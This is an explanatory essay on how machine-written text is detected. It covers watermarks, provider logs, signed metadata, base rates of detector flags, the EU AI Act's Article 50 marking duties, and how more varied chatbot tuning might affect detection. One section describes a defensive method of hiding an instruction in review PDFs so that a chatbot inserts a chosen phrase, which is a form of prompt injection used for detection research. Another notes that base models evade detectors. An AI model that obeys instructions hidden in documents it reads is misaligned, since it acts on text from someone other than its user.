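Models normally add a watermark as they write, but they can also add one to existing text by rewriting it. Publishers could use this to trace copies of their work or check whether a developer trained a model on it. Fernandez and colleagues found that the method worked well on novels and encyclopedia articles. Larger models preserved the meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because their output was more predictable. Gemma 3 models of every size had such low entropy that the researchers call them unsuitable for this use.

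Rewritten code was harder to detect because it still has to run. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flagged none of the working programs from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even at the highest temperature. At that temperature, it flagged 29% of the working programs from the 8-billion-parameter model, but 29% of all the programs that model rewrote failed their tests.

This use also changes what a watermark proves. If a novelist uses a model to watermark their own chapter, the mark correctly identifies the model that chose the final wording, but the novelist still wrote the story.

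### Provider logs and signed metadata

Krishna and colleagues proposed searching the provider's logs as a defence against paraphrasing. The provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider looks for a stored answer with a similar meaning and flags the text if the match is close enough. Rewording does limited damage because the search compares meanings. However, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a 75% drop in accuracy after five rounds of paraphrasing, and adds that some of those texts may have changed in meaning.

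Checking a text against a log of the model's outputs still works when entropy is low, since even a completely predictable answer is in the log. But a match is less informative, because a person could easily have written the same thing. More varied answers would be more distinctive, but a log full of them would also contain more near-matches for human-written texts. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Dathathri and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that the provider would have to store and search every user's conversations.

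Signed metadata works regardless of how the text is worded. The provider attaches a record of the text's origin and a digital signature computed from the exact text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the text nor the record has changed. This works for text of any length. But editing one character invalidates the signature, and the record is lost when someone copies and pastes the text.

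| Tool | What it needs from the text | Whose cooperation it needs | Likely effect of restored diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot or trained detector | wording unlike human writing | nobody's | weaker, if the wording becomes more human |
| Watermark during writing | entropy per token | whoever runs the model | stronger, if entropy per token rises |
| Watermark by rewriting | entropy in the rewriting model | whoever does the rewriting | stronger, if the rewriting model has more entropy |
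| Log search | a distinctive meaning that survives editing | the provider, which must store all output | unclear, probably small |
| Signed metadata | no changes at all | the provider, and everyone who passes the text on | none |

Someone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can leave out the watermark, the log and the metadata. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. When all three are missing, only detectors that work from the text alone remain, and restoring diversity could weaken them.

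## What would this mean for detecting misuse?

If restoring diversity made chatbot text harder to detect, it would mainly affect people who paste an assistant's answer unchanged, because current detectors catch almost all of that text. An organised group that runs its own models can already produce text that detectors miss. European law now requires providers to mark machine-written text, which could make up for some of the lost detection. But many people who need to check text, such as teachers and journal editors, may not be able to read the marks.

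### Who uses detectors, and for what?

Peer review is a well-documented case. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large AI conference, were written with help from a language model. Those reviews often gave higher scores than human-written ones. The US National Institutes of Health has banned its reviewers from using generative AI to write critiques of grant proposals. Such bans are hard to enforce because detectors do not reliably distinguish reviews written by a model from those only polished by one, and many venues allow polishing.

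Rao and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on style. The organisers hide an instruction in the PDF of each paper, and a reviewer who uploads the file to a chatbot unknowingly passes the instruction on. The chatbot then adds a phrase to the review that the organisers picked at random, such as a made-up citation. On average, the citation appeared in 98.6% of machine-written reviews, and over 94% of reviews containing the chosen phrase still had it after another model paraphrased them.

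A human reviewer could match the citation only by luck, with a chance of at most 1 in 109,989. Over 10,000 human reviews, the chance of at least one match could be as high as 9%. To keep that overall risk below 5%, the Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for running many tests, requires a false positive rate of 5 in a million per review. A lucky match has a chance of about 9 in a million, so the correction would allow no flags at all. Rao and colleagues designed a less conservative test, which wrongly flagged none of more than 10,000 reviews.

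More varied chatbot prose shouldn't weaken this method, because it depends on the model obeying the hidden instruction. But newer models may be better at ignoring such instructions, and the method works only when the organisers control the document that people upload.

A detector that relies on style can wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, which an average false positive rate doesn't show. Suppose the rate is 1% because one reviewer in 100 naturally writes like a chatbot. The detector will then flag that reviewer every time. Ten flags on ten reviews would look like overwhelming proof, even though the same error caused all of them. Pooling many texts by the same writer, which helps against a bot account, can therefore make a false accusation look stronger.

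Shops and review sites deal with much shorter texts. Jabarian and Imas give product reviews as one reason to want detectors, and commercial detectors did well on the Amazon reviews in their test, which averaged about 80 words. But the researchers generated the machine reviews themselves, so the test doesn't show how many fakes a detector would catch on a real site. A detector also can't tell whether a review is honest, since a real customer may ask a chatbot to write one and a paid reviewer may write a false one by hand.

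Fabricated news has the same complication, since a chatbot can write up a true story as easily as a false one. For influence campaigns, the closest evidence above is from Pagan and colleagues, whose classifiers could usually separate imitated social media replies from real ones. That was a laboratory test, so it doesn't show that a detector has exposed a campaign. Investigators of a real campaign would also have evidence besides wording, such as accounts that post the same links at the same times.

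In education, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* ran commercial detectors on essays from real applicants. In publishing, Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that editors use detectors to screen submissions, and that some writers say the tools have wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

### How much is a flag worth?

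When a detector catches less machine text, each of its flags also becomes less trustworthy:

share of flags that are right = m × d ÷ (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of texts that are machine-written, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are machine-written and that a detector has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the strict cap that Jabarian and Imas tested. The detector wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,900 human texts. If it catches 99 of the 100 machine texts, about two-thirds of its flags are correct, but if it catches only 10, about one-sixth are. Pangram's detection rate on base-model text was close to 10% in the comparison by Anand and colleagues.

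The last two rows of the table use the ICLR estimate of 15.8% instead, treating every assisted review as machine-written to keep the example simple.

| Machine-written texts | Detection rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 50 | 67% |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 15.8% | 99% | 1,564 | 42 | 97% |
| 15.8% | 10% | 158 | 42 | 79% |

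The lower detection rate removes most of the correct flags but doesn't change the number of people wrongly flagged. For two in three flags to be correct again in the 1% case, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.05%. That would require a stricter threshold, which would probably lower the detection rate further.

Where machine text is common, a weak detector's flags are still mostly right, but it misses nine in ten machine texts. Jabarian and Imas compare detectors by their cost per correctly flagged text, which would rise about tenfold if the detection rate fell from 99% to 10% and fees stayed the same.

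How many errors an organisation can accept depends on what it does with flagged text. A review site that holds back a suspicious post for a second look can tolerate more false positives than a university that opens a disciplinary case. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education. Under this cap, a detector is unlikely to flag a student who only used a grammar checker, but it may miss more text that a model wrote in full.

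### Two kinds of user

A change in mainstream tuning would affect some users far more than others. The table compares a person who pastes a commercial assistant's default output with an organised group that runs open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| | Pastes an assistant's answer | Runs open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the model's tuning | the provider | the group |
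| Watermark | present if the provider adds one | the group can leave it out |
| Provider's log | possible | none |
| Detection from wording today | nearly always succeeds | often fails on base-model text |
| If mainstream tuning became more varied | harder from wording, easier from a watermark if entropy per token rises | little direct change |

The first kind of user doesn't try to disguise the text. This group probably includes most students who hand in a chatbot's essay and most reviewers who upload a paper and submit the chatbot's answer as their review. Their text could still become harder to detect if the provider changed the model's recognisable style.

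Organised groups can already produce text that is harder to detect by using a base model or training a tuned one further. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* reports that Pangram flags very little text from the largest base models. Diversity-restoring training might give everyone else the same ability, but keeping commercial assistants uniform would not take it away from organised groups, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

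However, base models follow instructions poorly, and in Anand and colleagues' comparison a judge model usually rated their text as less fluent. If developers released open-weight models that both followed instructions well and varied their wording, an organised group could get both qualities from one model. The effect on such a group would therefore depend on what developers do with open-weight models and hardly at all on commercial assistants.

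Not everyone fits these descriptions. An influence campaign may use a commercial assistant for convenience, and then its text is as easy to detect as a student's. Other people paste a chatbot's answer into a rewriting tool, which can already weaken detection. More varied tuning would matter less for them than for people who leave the answer unchanged.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must ensure that generated text is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply when a system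 only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.

Under the EU's AI Act, deployers who publish machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is machine-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spelling check doesn't count as review, and private use falls outside the Act. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay therefore doesn't have to label it under the Act, although the provider should still have marked the text. A site that publishes machine-written fake news would have to label it, but is unlikely to comply.

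| Date | What happened or will happen |
| --- | --- |
| June 10, 2026 | The Commission published the final code of practice |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 50 began to apply |
| December 2, 2026 | The marking duty began to apply to systems that were on the market before August 2 |
| February 2, 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

The four-month delay for older systems comes from an amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The delay covers only marking, so the labelling duty for deployers has applied since August. The same law makes the Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions, the sole enforcer where one company provides both the model and the system built on it. National authorities handle most other cases. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

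The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are not on the Commission's list. They would still have to obey the law for systems they offer in the EU, but would have to show compliance in another way.

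The code calls for at least two layers of marking for most content, but only one for plain text, which can't carry metadata. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. An 80-word product review has about 100 tokens, so the code wouldn't require a watermark on a typical Amazon review. The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, which usually has too little entropy for a strong watermark anyway.

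Provider logs are optional under the code. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), logging suits text better than images or sound, but isn't enough on its own to meet Article 50. Forensic detection, meaning detection of content that has no mark or has lost it, is also optional (Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code therefore doesn't require style-based detectors, which restored diversity might weaken.

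### Who can read the marks?

A watermark helps a teacher only if the teacher can test for it. Signatories must provide a detection tool, usually free of charge. Freshfields lists groups that must always get free access without limits on volume, including regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Schools, scientific conferences and review sites are not on that list. According to PLMJ, the code also restricts less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists.

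Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector available to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output, among others. Anthropic plans to widen access. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. OpenAI told users that it would extend its provenance signals to text but gave no date. It had reportedly built a text watermark earlier but held it back because people might get around it.

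Even a correct detection can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear when Claude only proofread, formatted or translated a person's writing. A teacher who allows help with grammar can therefore infer very little about misuse from the mark. Article 50 doesn't require providers to mark text that has only had standard editing, but it doesn't stop them from marking it.

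Open-weight models remain the largest gap. The first draft of the code suggested that developers build marks into the weights during training (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2025), but the final version softened its requirements for model-level marking. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, had asked for stronger rules on open-weight models in its comments on the second draft. Such rules would help detect misuse by people who use a new open model without modifying it, but would help less with groups that use older models or retrain new ones.

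### Should tuned text stay recognisable?

Style is the only evidence of a text's origin that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, so losing it would matter most where a watermark is missing or unreadable.

Several groups want machine text to be detectable, but none of their positions requires chatbots to keep a uniform style. European law requires machine text to be marked so that it can be detected, and WITNESS wants stricter rules for open-weight models. Saito and colleagues trained models to be easier to detect and found that the text could improve at the same time. With a method like theirs, a provider could give up the general chatbot style and still keep its own models detectable.

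A chatbot's recognisable style may also become weaker evidence of machine authorship without any change in tuning, because people can pick up its habits. Rao and colleagues point out that reviewers' writing can change as they read machine text or use permitted help. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and want regular public audits of detectors, like stress tests for banks.

One argument for diversity is better writing. Lanchantin and colleagues made stories far more varied than ordinary preference training does, and readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study preferred excerpts from a model that no longer wrote like a chatbot. Another is that if millions of people ask the same assistant a contested question and get much the same answer, one company's tuning could have a large influence on public debate. More varied opinions don't require more varied prose, so they might make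 detection only slightly harder.

Despite people's hopes, more varied models might not reduce false accusations, a problem that Liang and colleagues documented for second-language writers. A detector's false positive rate depends only on its threshold and on human texts, so today's detectors would wrongly flag just as many people after the chatbots changed. Developers would have to retrain their detectors. If machine text then resembled many kinds of human writing instead of mostly formal prose, the errors might spread more evenly. Formal and second-language writers would be flagged less often, but other people might be flagged for the first time.

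Restoring diversity and keeping misuse detectable conflict least for commercial assistants, because a stronger watermark could make up for a less recognisable style. But the watermark would help teachers only if the provider had given schools access to its detector. A provider that wants to achieve both aims would do better to widen that access before restoring diversity.
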